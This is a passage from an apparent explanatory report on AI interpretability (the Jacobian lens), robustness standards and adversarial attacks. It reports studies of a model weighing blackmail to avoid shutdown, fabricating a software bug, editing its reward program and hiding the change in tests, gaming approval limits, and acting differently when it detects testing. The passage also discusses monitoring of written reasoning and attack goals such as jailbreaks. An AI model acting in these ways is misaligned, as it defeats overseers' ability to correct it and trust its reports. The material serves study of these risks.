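$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

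where *t* is the position of the changed token, *t′* is the same position or a later one, and $W_U$ holds the weights that turn final activations into word scores. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many texts removes effects peculiar to one context and leaves the model's general tendency to use each word.

In one test, the model answered 8 to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At intermediate layers, "spider" was high on the list, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", without changing the rest of the activations, and the answer changed to 6.

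Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new intermediate step in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The pattern for "spider" might already contain some of the pattern for "8", in which case the swap would have replaced the answer directly. They checked this by swapping the answers themselves. Those swaps took effect at later layers, which suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it had worked out the answer.

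These word patterns make up only a small part of a model's activity. In a further test on 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues located each intermediate concept by another method and split its representation into a part that matched word patterns and a remainder. The matching part usually accounted for 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant word patterns fixed.

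Another experiment showed that the lens can miss how a model does a routine task. Given a passage in Spanish, the model could name the language and a famous author who wrote in it. After the researchers replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one, it answered "French" and offered Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was on the lens's list in every case, but the model did not rely on that pattern to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might also bypass the patterns that the lens can read.

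#### What the lens adds to an audit

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a staged test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens's lists included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the patterns for words associated with tests and simulations, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

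The model's good conduct depended partly on internal signs that the situation was staged, which matters to anyone who relies on behavioural tests. In most of the altered runs, though, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons. The 7% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail a real executive, because removing the patterns puts the model into a state it would not reach in ordinary use.

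Gurnee and colleagues checked whether "reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of a response from the model with the hidden objective. They did, even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", and neither word appeared in a version of the model without the objective. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to recognise that "reward" and "bias" mattered among ordinary entries such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot". The four teams in 2025 faced that harder task.

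The lens has other limits. It can list only single tokens, so "prompt injection" (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) appears as two separate words. It does not show how concepts relate to each other, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. Anthropic did this work on its own models, but its paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the company has released code for the main methods and helped build a demonstration on models with public weights, so outsiders can test whether the results hold on other models.

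Gurnee and colleagues also used what they had learned to change a model. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on honesty when interrupted during a task and asked for one. They tested it on transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, asking for a progress report but not for a reflection. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22. Few results in the field connect an internal change so directly to better behaviour, though the gain was harder to reverse on a second test of deception.

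### The dispute over whether it will work

Amodei's case for urgency starts with deception. A developer cannot tell whether a model is deceptive from what it does or says, because a deceptive model would behave well. Its internal computations should be harder to fake. He wants a check-up, which he compares to an MRI scan, that would be very likely to find a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025 he bet that the field would develop one within five to ten years, but he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The lens it published in July 2026 falls well short of that goal.

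*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), published a month after Amodei's essay, argues that mechanistic interpretability is based on a mistaken view of what a model is. It compares AI models to other complex systems such as the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and the paper argues that if a person could understand them from a one-paragraph explanation, such a large model would not have been needed. A shorter explanation, it says, has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

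They also point to the field's record, and conclude that returns have been "roughly nonexistent". In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023, Google DeepMind spent months identifying components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but the components did less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after a simple baseline outperformed them at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

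Hendrycks and Hiscott count saliency maps among the failures because some of them fail the test with scrambled weights. But saliency maps are a form of feature attribution, which is a different kind of research from work on circuits or patching, and researchers can reject one without rejecting the other. The argument about compression is a strong objection to trying to explain a whole model. It is weaker when an evaluator has a narrow question, such as whether a model behaves differently in one scenario when it sees signs that it is being tested. The evaluator then only has to explain that effect, and the explanation can be short.

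Hendrycks and Hiscott favour looking inside models through representation engineering, which works with patterns spread across many neurons rather than the detailed wiring. The Jacobian lens is closer to this than to the original aim of taking a model apart piece by piece. The 2026 results therefore count against the claim that studying internals yields almost nothing, but they also give some support to the view that researchers should start at a higher level.

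The strongest criticism is probably one from within the field, Nanda's (2025) *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda gives up his earlier view that interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws but argues that interpretability has flaws that are no easier to fix. Its tools introduce errors, superposition makes their results hard to read, and researchers have no known correct answers against which to check an explanation. Above all, it is hard to prove that something is absent, because an auditor who finds no deceptive circuit may have missed one.

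Nanda was writing about superintelligent systems, and suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wanted interpretability as one of several imperfect defences for less powerful systems. He admitted that he could not predict what would happen if large numbers of AI systems took over the research. He later edited the essay to note that Amodei had not explicitly claimed that interpretability was the only reliable path.

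Readers disagreed about how much of a model auditors would need to understand. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they wouldn't need to prove that nothing was hidden in the rest, because they could discard it and run only the part they understood. Another replied that published explanations accounted for at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they covered. Nanda added that the reconstructed part could still carry hidden information, for example in the exact values of its features.

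Another reply supports Amodei's side. Commercial chatbots get much more training to sound friendly and harmless than the models in academic experiments do. Questioning a model about its goals may therefore work better in experiments than on a commercial product, where evidence from the model's internals might be more reliable. Nobody in the exchange tested this, but the blackmail scenario shows that a model's unaltered behaviour can fail to reveal something present in its internals.

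Google DeepMind's team has since moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on tasks where researchers can measure success with current models, as Nanda described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* in December 2025. He cited Anthropic's work on signs of test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where adding a pattern to the activations had worked better than more complex methods. Introducing his interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin summed up Nanda's view by calling the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

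The two ambitions call for different projects. A team that wants to explain how a model works might spend three years on one circuit and learn something true that has no immediate use. A pragmatic team might deliver a probe that catches 95% of harmful requests in a test without being able to explain why it works. Both teams would call their work interpretability, so DARPA's AI Forge programme, which has a challenge on causal interpretability, would have to decide which kind to fund.

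### Whether reading a model's written reasoning counts

Many recent models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. A supervisor or a second AI model can check it for signs of bad intent. This seems to count as interpretability under the broad definition. It also takes much less effort than searching activations, and Nanda thought it a more obvious place to start.

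He still classes it as a black-box method, because the reader examines the model's text and not the computation that produced it. The distinction matters when the text does not match the computation, as in Turpin and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment.

There is some reason to trust a model's written reasoning on hard problems. A model can do only so much work between one token and the next, so it may need to write down intermediate results to use them later. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence for this using a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the most active word patterns damaged the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which suggests that it relied partly on the written steps.

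Models can also do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49 directly, and the lens's lists contained 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers. During an audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert a fake one. The word "fake" appeared in the lens's list before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

Supervisors can also rely on the text more with some models than with others. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that written reasoning had become a less dependable way to understand GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. One reader of Nanda's essay, who works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, had expected this kind of problem. He thought it reasonably likely that the most worrying systems would be able to reason in a form people could not read, and said his group's research assumed that no readable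 reasoning would be available.

Reading the text does not by itself meet the definition of mechanistic interpretability, because it identifies no internal cause. A researcher can get closer by editing the text. If she deletes the sentence about the desert from the agent's reasoning and the agent still orders 400 filters, that sentence probably did not produce the number. This resembles patching, except that she changes words instead of activations. An agency that wanted to fund or exclude this work would have to say so in its solicitation, because applicants could reasonably read "interpretability" as including it or not.

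### What advocates ask governments to fund

Several proposals from 2025 ask the US government to support interpretability by name, and use the term to mean knowledge of a model's internal workings. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* in response to the White House's request for ideas for the Action Plan. They argued that the country that understands AI will dominate it, as they believe happened in biotechnology. They were mainly concerned with researchers' access to models. Probing and patching require reading and changing a model's activations, which researchers cannot do if a company lets them see only the outputs. Bau and colleagues complained that American industry lags behind foreign competitors in providing this access, and offered the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research system, as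 a secure way to provide it.

The Federation of American Scientists memo of June 2025 is more specific about money, though it gives no amount. It recommends that the White House make interpretability a "strategic priority" in the national AI research plan. The budget office could then tell agencies to follow that priority, and DARPA and NSF would include it in their funding requests to Congress. The suggested methods include grants, prizes, tax credits for companies that do the research, and government commitments to be the first buyer of tools that work.

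The memo also proposes research agreements under which agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups would attack AI systems intended for high-stakes uses, then study the models' internals to repair the weaknesses. Its third request is for federal buyers to prefer interpretable systems, for example by counting a lack of understanding against a bid. That would require ranking systems by interpretability, which the memo acknowledges is difficult at present. No developer can yet give a full mechanistic account of an advanced model. A procurement officer might instead reward the product with the most convincing on-screen explanations, which would bring back the problem of plausible but false explanations.

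The memo suggests that better knowledge of a model's internals could help developers correct outdated facts, make the model forget secrets and block jailbreaks. Amodei also hopes it will help block jailbreaks, but he asks governments for different policies. He wants light-touch rules that require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also wants controls on chip exports to China, to give researchers more time. He opposes making companies run "MRI" tests for now, because it is not yet clear what a law should require them to do.

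Other requests were broader. The think tank IFP, in its own response to the White House, called for research "moonshots" on AI reliability and security. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo that the Federation of American Scientists also published in June 2025, proposes a research consortium led by DARPA and NSF, and a fellowship programme that would cost about $40 million a year, including its grants. The memo calls for "scientific methods to understand emergent behaviors and capabilities" and makes evaluations, which test what a model does, central. Teams could apply for that money whether they study circuits or never look inside a model.

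## Robustness as reliability when conditions change

An office can check whether its agent keeps working when a supplier changes its catalogue or a unit moves to the desert, even if the office knows nothing about the agent's internal workings. Standards bodies usually mean something like this continued reliability by "robustness". NIST's risk management framework defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The wording comes from ISO/IEC (2022), a vocabulary of trustworthiness by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. They wrote the definition for information technology in general, so it would apply to a payroll database as well as a neural network.

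NIST defines reliability separately, as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. An agent that drafts good orders all year at its home depot is reliable in that narrow sense, but that record is little evidence of its robustness. NIST also extends the definition of robustness it borrowed to cover unanticipated uses, and says a system in an unexpected setting should minimise potential harm to people. An agent that cannot make sense of a request for morphine would therefore do better to leave the form blank than to guess a quantity.

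The international standards written specifically for AI define robustness more strictly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023) is a general AI vocabulary that European standards bodies adopted without changing the text. A draft standard on testing neural networks, ISO/IEC (2025), takes its terms from that vocabulary and defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No system can meet that definition, and the agent would fail it if somebody deleted the stock records. NIST's "a variety of circumstances" is too weak, since two circumstances would satisfy it.

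The word "performance" can also mislead. arc42, a collection of software quality definitions, notes that software engineers usually use it to mean speed and efficiency, while AI specialists use it to mean how well a system does its intended tasks. A buyer could take a promise of stable performance to mean only that the agent will not slow down.

### Errors, faults and inconsistencies in the EU's AI Act

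Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 15* gives in full, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. In the supply office, a clerk who types a date in the wrong box makes an error, a stock database that goes offline has a fault, and two catalogues that give different pack sizes are inconsistent.

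The Act allows providers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. An agent that stops and hands its work to a clerk might therefore comply, even though its own performance has dropped to zero. The same agent would not be robust under a literal reading of the international definition. The Act's approach seems more sensible for high-stakes work, where a system that stops is often safer than one that continues to perform badly.

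Article 15(4) also covers systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Their biased outputs can influence the inputs they later learn from, which the Act calls a feedback loop. Suppose the agent orders too many filters and a busy officer signs the form. The order becomes part of next year's training data, and the agent learns that the larger quantity is normal. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. Article 15(5) covers attackers separately.

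A system can also perform worse when nothing around it has gone wrong. Units in a new theatre of operations may send requests that are accurate, complete and consistent, but unlike anything in the agent's training data. Such a request is not obviously an error, a fault or an inconsistency. A lawyer arguing that the Act covers it would probably rely on Article 15(1), which requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, or on Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. As quoted in a non-binding guide for companies by Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), the recital adds "unexpected situations" to the list of errors, faults and inconsistencies.

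### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Act sets general objectives for robustness without metrics or thresholds. It points out that a system can be robust in one setting and not in another, so the word has no definite meaning until somebody states what must remain stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what").

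They build on the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote, who treat robustness as a relation with four parts. For the supply office, these might be:

- **Target**, the thing that should stay stable: the share of orders the agent drafts correctly.
- **Modifier**, the thing that changes: where the requests come from.
- **Domain**, the range of changes that counts: anything up to 60% of requests coming from a new theatre.
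- **Tolerance**, how much the target may move: a fall of no more than five percentage points.

Engineers can test the whole statement, and changing any part of it can change the result. For example, the agent may keep its forms complete but get quantities wrong, which would make it robust for completeness but not for correctness. It may also work in new places but fail with new suppliers.

The choice of target also depends on which mistakes matter. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should let through as few harmful videos as possible, even if it also blocks many suitable ones. A shop may prefer to catch nearly every thief and accept false alarms. So two teams could measure the same drop in overall accuracy and reasonably disagree about whether it mattered.

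The relevant changes vary just as much. Freiesleben and Grote note that resistance to attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter for a model that an epidemiologist uses to forecast the spread of a virus. A hospital scanner may need to cope with different machines, patient sizes and radiation doses. Tamponi and colleagues therefore want general standards that supply common terms, separate standards for particular fields, and a shared collection of tests that companies can add to. This would leave less to each company's judgement, although somebody would have to keep the collection up to date.

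Official guidance differs on how much change robustness should cover. AESIA concentrates on inputs that were absent from the training data but still fall within the system's domain, the range of situations its designers meant it to handle. In one of its examples, the provider of a system that detects false reports takes equal numbers of true and false reports, changes 5% of the words in each at random, and checks whether the classifications stay consistent. This tests robustness to small changes in wording, but it would not show how the system handles a kind of crime that emerged after its developers trained it.

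The ISO/IEC draft covers both in-domain and out-of-distribution robustness. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, background noise tests in-domain robustness and Austrian German tests out-of-distribution robustness. The draft also counts adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause a mistake, as part of in-domain robustness. A research team could therefore cite the draft to support work on either accents or adversarial attacks.

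### How a change in the mix of orders lowers accuracy

A distribution, in this context, describes which kinds of case occur and how often. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained or tested on and the one it meets in use. For a model *f* and a distribution *P*, the expected error is

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\bigl[\ell(f(x),y)\bigr]$$

where *x* is a request, *y* is the correct order for it, and ℓ is 1 if the model's order is wrong and 0 if it is right. The expected error is then the share of orders the model gets wrong. Training and testing tell the office about $R_{\text{train}}(f)$, but what matters to the units is $R_{\text{deploy}}(f)$, the error on requests that arrive once the agent is in use. The two are equal if the distributions match. Otherwise the office has no general guarantee about the gap between them.

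Suppose the agent drafts 98% of routine orders correctly, but only 70% of orders from a new theatre. If a share *p* of all orders comes from the new theatre, overall accuracy is

$$0.98(1-p) + 0.70p = 0.98 - 0.28p$$

| Share of orders from the new theatre | Overall accuracy | Wrong orders per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.6% | 34 |
| 60% | 81.2% | 188 |

The office makes more than five times as many mistakes at 60% as at 5%, although the agent has not changed. The agent was always bad at these orders, but the weakness was hidden in testing because they made up only 5% of the test cases.

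Overall accuracy has fallen by 15.4 points, so the agent fails the five-point limit. If the office had set the domain at 20% instead of 60%, accuracy would have fallen only 4.2 points, to 92.4%, and the same agent would have passed. The ISO/IEC draft gives a similar example, in which developers design a speech recogniser for equal numbers of men and women and a customer uses it where 80% of the speakers are men. The draft treats any resulting difference in performance as a robustness concern.

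In other kinds of shift, the right answer changes while the requests stay the same. Suppose the army decides that each generator needs two spare filters instead of one. A unit with 40 generators sends the same request as last year, but the correct order is now 80 filters. An agent that learned from old orders would get almost every such request wrong. A program that looked for unusual requests would not help, because these requests are ordinary.

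#### Passing a test, or knowing when to stop

Under the ISO/IEC draft, an organisation can test robustness by measuring performance in expected conditions and again in unexpected ones. It must choose the largest acceptable drop in performance beforehand. If the measured drop is smaller, the system counts as robust in that respect.

This rule prevents a developer from choosing a convenient limit after seeing the results, but a consistently poor system can still pass. With a five-point limit on the drop in accuracy, an agent that goes from 60% to 59% passes and one that goes from 98% to 90% fails, though most officers would rather have the second. A buyer therefore needs to set a minimum level of performance too.

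The drafters also allow a system to be robust through organisational measures, such as detecting an unfamiliar input and handing it to a person. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 orders, 600 of them from the new theatre. A detector flags 540 of the new orders and none of the routine ones, and officers draft the flagged orders themselves. The agent handles the remaining 400 routine orders and 60 new ones and gets 434 of the 460 right. That is 94.3%, much better than the 81.2% it gets when it handles all 1,000, but officers now draft more than half of the orders, so the office would have to decide whether the agent was still useful.

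### Research programmes built on this meaning

DARPA launched Assured Autonomy in 2017 to find ways to assure the safety of vehicles, aircraft and other physical systems that contain learned components. Engineers traditionally establish that a machine is safe before it enters service. DARPA wanted "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional safety case during design, then use monitors to update it as the machine and its surroundings change.

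One of the programme's test cases was an experimental Boeing system that used a camera and a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. In 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues tested it in a flight simulator. They wrote a program that described a range of conditions, including different times of day and weather, and used software to search that range for failures. The aircraft strayed far from the centreline in some conditions and left the runway in others. The researchers grouped the failures, ran further tests to confirm the causes, and retrained the network on new images. This removed several kinds of failure and improved the system overall.

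The search was more informative than a fixed test set because it looked for conditions in which the aircraft failed. But it could find only failures that the simulator could represent. The taxiing problem also suited this method unusually well, since engineers can measure an aircraft's distance from a painted line. Measuring whether an order for 400 filters meets a unit's needs is harder, and nobody has a simulator that covers everything a supply office might encounter.

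NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023, with Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures as philanthropic partners. Applicants had to specify precisely what safety guarantee the whole system would provide, and to support it with mathematical proof or with analysis backed by experiments. NSF accepted that proving a system safe for every possible input might be impossible, so researchers could instead establish safety on systematically generated data from realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions. They also had to consider unforeseen hazards, for example by monitoring the system in use.

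NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better scores on standard tasks. A proposal to raise the agent's accuracy on routine orders from 98% to 99% would not have qualified on that basis, but one to bound its errors in a new theatre might have. NSF also invited methods for inspecting the internal logic of learned models, to find unexpected behaviour that black-box tests would miss. Researchers who would normally call their work interpretability could therefore apply to a programme about safety under unfamiliar conditions.

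The first 11 awards, worth $10.9 million, went out in late 2023. They included work on electric power systems whose operating conditions shift, difficult driving scenarios for testing autonomous vehicles, and the theory of generative AI safety. The projects were more varied than Assured Autonomy's, but most still concerned systems for which engineers could define a dangerous state.

### Staying competent while pursuing the wrong goal

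In both programmes, researchers mostly worried that a system would become less capable in new conditions. Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, in which the system remains capable but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with simple video games. In one, CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The program rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles and monsters skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

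The reward was correct, but in training the agent could earn it equally well by pursuing the coin or by heading for the end of the level, so it had no reason to learn one goal rather than the other. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the failure became much less common. This is encouraging, but it helps only developers who already suspect which two goals the system might confuse.

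Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind published further examples later that year. In a simulated world, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and collected penalties. They found a milder case in Gopher, a large language model. They gave it examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables before calculating an answer. When given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a pointless question before answering.

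Researchers have since looked for more worrying cases in language models. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn a higher score by cheating, starting with flattery of a user's political views. They then tested it on a task it had not trained on, where it could edit the program that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered tests to hide the change. A comparison model without this training never edited the program in 100,000 trials.

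These numbers are small, and the experiment is not a pure case of goal misgeneralization, because the training tasks rewarded cheating. The developers' instructions to the model were faulty from the start, unlike the reward in CoinRun. But the habit spread from flattery to a quite different and more serious action. That action took some programming skill, so the failure was hardly due to incompetence.

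#### Whether a measure of performance would reveal it

The supply agent could fail in the same way if it has learned to obtain signatures instead of meeting units' needs. Suppose officers in the new theatre sign any order under $10,000 without reading it, but examine larger ones carefully. The agent might start splitting large orders into small ones, and adding items that suppliers offer at just under the limit. A merely confused agent would produce a different pattern:

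| What the office measures in the new theatre | A confused agent | An agent that seeks signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Forms that are complete and correctly filled in | Falls | Stays high |
| Orders that officers sign | Falls | Stays high |
| Orders that meet the unit's needs | Falls | Falls |

A definition based on performance covers the second agent in principle, because performance means success at the intended task. In practice, the office will often measure signatures, because it already has them and would have to visit the units to check needs. It would then conclude that the agent was robust. Langosco and colleagues saw their agent's failure only because they moved the coin and counted how often the agent got it. The agent would have scored excellently on new levels with the coin in its usual place.

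Even if the office measures needs, it learns only that both agents have got worse, not why. The cause matters because more practice on orders from the new theatre would probably help the confused agent, but might make the agent that seeks signatures better at obtaining them. A limit on the average drop is also a poor safeguard against rare but deliberate misconduct. Under a five-point limit, the office would accept an agent that drafted 2% more orders wrongly, even if each of those orders diverted ammunition.

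The ISO/IEC draft contains a more useful idea, called reachability. Testers specify a set of states, then check whether an agent can reach them through a sequence of actions. AESIA explains that these may be goals to achieve or failures to avoid. The office could specify that the agent must never split an order to stay below an approval limit, and any violation would count as a failure, regardless of average accuracy. But someone has to think of the forbidden state beforehand, and the draft warns that statistical testing can miss sequences that lead to it.

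NIST's requirement to minimise harm in unexpected settings also covers more than accuracy, since a skilful agent with the wrong goal may do more harm than a clumsy one. DARPA avoids this difficulty in AI Forge by classifying goal misgeneralization as a problem of control instead of robustness.

### How large models cope with unfamiliar conditions

Larger models trained on more varied data often handle distribution shift much better than earlier models. In 2021, OpenAI compared its image model CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, with an older network trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Both classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and the older network 25.2%. On photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, CLIP scored 72.3% and the older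 network 32.6%.

CLIP may have done better partly because less of this material was new to it. Alex Fang and colleagues investigated several possible causes in 2022 and concluded that the diversity of the training images was the main one. In 2024, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings and other artistic images from a large training set and trained CLIP models on the remaining photographs. These models were considerably worse at recognising drawings. The experiment suggests that a model trained on most kinds of picture may still do badly on an unfamiliar kind, though it will rarely be given one.

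This makes the standards harder to apply. To test out-of-distribution robustness, a buyer has to know the training distribution, and companies seldom disclose everything they used to train a large model. The supply office could collect 1,000 orders from a new theatre without knowing whether the underlying model had been trained on thousands of similar ones from the internet. A high score would be good news, but the office could not use it to predict how the agent would cope with something nobody had written about.

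In 2024, researchers at Scale AI tested language models for this problem with more than 1,000 new school mathematics questions, written to match a popular public test in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the public ones or close variants. The most advanced models showed little or no drop. This is good evidence that they had learned more than the answers, although new questions of the same type are only a mild change in conditions.

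Evidence about whether good behaviour carries over is harder to interpret. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two reasoning models to follow written principles against deception and covert action, then tested them in many situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. This is an excellent result by the usual standard for robustness under shift, but the models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert actions.

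Whether a model is being tested is therefore one of the conditions that can change, as Gurnee and colleagues' staged blackmail scenario also suggests. An evaluator can vary the supplier, the climate and the kind of order, but every case is still part of an evaluation. If a model can detect this, even a very varied set of tests may leave out the most important change, from testing to use.

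## Robustness as resistance to deliberate attack

An attacker looks for conditions in which the supply agent fails and then brings them about. Even if the agent gets 999,999 orders in a million right, a dishonest supplier can exploit the one it gets wrong if he can find and repeat it. Security researchers therefore start from a threat model, a description of who is attacking, what they can change and what they want. The supplier can edit his own catalogue but not the model's weights, and he wants more orders. A foreign intelligence service might tamper with the model before the office downloads it, to send ammunition to the wrong place in a war.

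Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out NIST's vocabulary for such attacks. They classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For generative AI, which includes language models, the goals are roughly these:

| Attacker's goal | Example in the supply office |
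|---|---|
| **Availability:** stop the system working | Text in a catalogue makes the agent abandon every form it starts |
| **Integrity:** make it produce the wrong output | Text in a catalogue steers orders to one supplier |
| **Privacy:** extract information | A supplier gets the agent to reveal a rival's prices |
| **Misuse:** obtain output the developer meant to block | A clerk gets an ammunition order without a code, usually through a jailbreak |

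Supply-chain attacks, in which a model arrives already tampered with, are a further group.

Vassilev and colleagues describe robustness as the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy, and cite NIST's risk management framework for this definition. But the framework defines robustness as steady performance in a variety of circumstances, and discusses adversarial examples and poisoning under a separate heading, "secure and resilient". Vassilev and colleagues also exclude failures that involve no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. Their index lists "misaligned outputs" as a violation of integrity, but an agent that learned the wrong goal in training without an attacker's involvement would apparently fall outside the taxonomy.

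The EU's AI Act treats resistance to deliberate attack as cybersecurity and keeps "robustness" for the errors and faults in Article 15(4). Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against tampering with training data or ready-made components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Hardening models against adversarial examples is therefore cybersecurity work under the Act, though the US government would call it robustness. Article 15(5) does not cover an agent that seeks signatures instead of meeting units' needs, since no third party has altered it.

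### How a small change can flip a decision

An adversarial example, an input altered to cause a mistake, can defeat even a very simple program. Suppose the office uses such a program to accept or reject suppliers' offers. It reads two numbers, a delivery record $x_1$ and a price $x_2$, both on the same scale, and calculates

$$\text{score} = 2x_1 - x_2$$

It accepts any offer with a positive score. A rival's offer of (1, 1) scores 1, so the program accepts it.

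The dishonest supplier can tamper with each number by up to ε, and wants the program to reject his rival. His best move is to lower the delivery record and raise the price, which gives

$$2(1-\varepsilon) - (1+\varepsilon) = 1 - 3\varepsilon$$

The score reaches zero when ε is one third, so any larger change can flip the decision. With a change of 0.4, the offer becomes (0.6, 1.4) and scores −0.2.

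A careless clerk who mistyped both numbers by 0.4 in random directions would flip the decision only one time in four. The gap between the effects of random errors and deliberate changes grows with the number of features. Suppose a program adds up 1,000 features, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and an input scores 1. Random errors of 0.01 in every feature mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.3. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can move it by 10. A photograph has many thousands of features, which is partly why a classifier can cope with a grainy picture and still fail on one with invisible alterations. A test of reliability under changed conditions could miss this weakness.

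The usual way to train against such attacks is to add an imaginary attacker to the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and *x*, *y* and ℓ are again the input, the right answer and the error. The attacker picks the change δ that makes the error as large as possible, without changing any feature by more than ε. Training then adjusts the weights to make this worst error as small as possible on average.

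For the program that judges offers, the attacker can always lower the score by 3ε, where 3 is the sum of the weights' sizes. Training against him favours smaller weights. With a weight of 1 on the delivery record and 0 on price, for example, the offer still scores 1, but he would have to change the delivery record by more than 1 to flip the decision. But the program now ignores price, so it will probably judge honest offers less well.

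Nobody has a formula for the change to a picture that would most mislead a neural network, so the training program searches for a damaging one at every step. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT did this in 2017 with a standard set of small pictures, letting the attacker alter each colour value by up to 8 levels on a 256-level scale. An ordinary network classified about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, but under 5% of altered ones. Their network classified about 87% of unaltered pictures and 46% of altered ones correctly. That is a large improvement, but a network that misclassifies more than half of the altered pictures is still far from secure.

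### Why published defences kept failing

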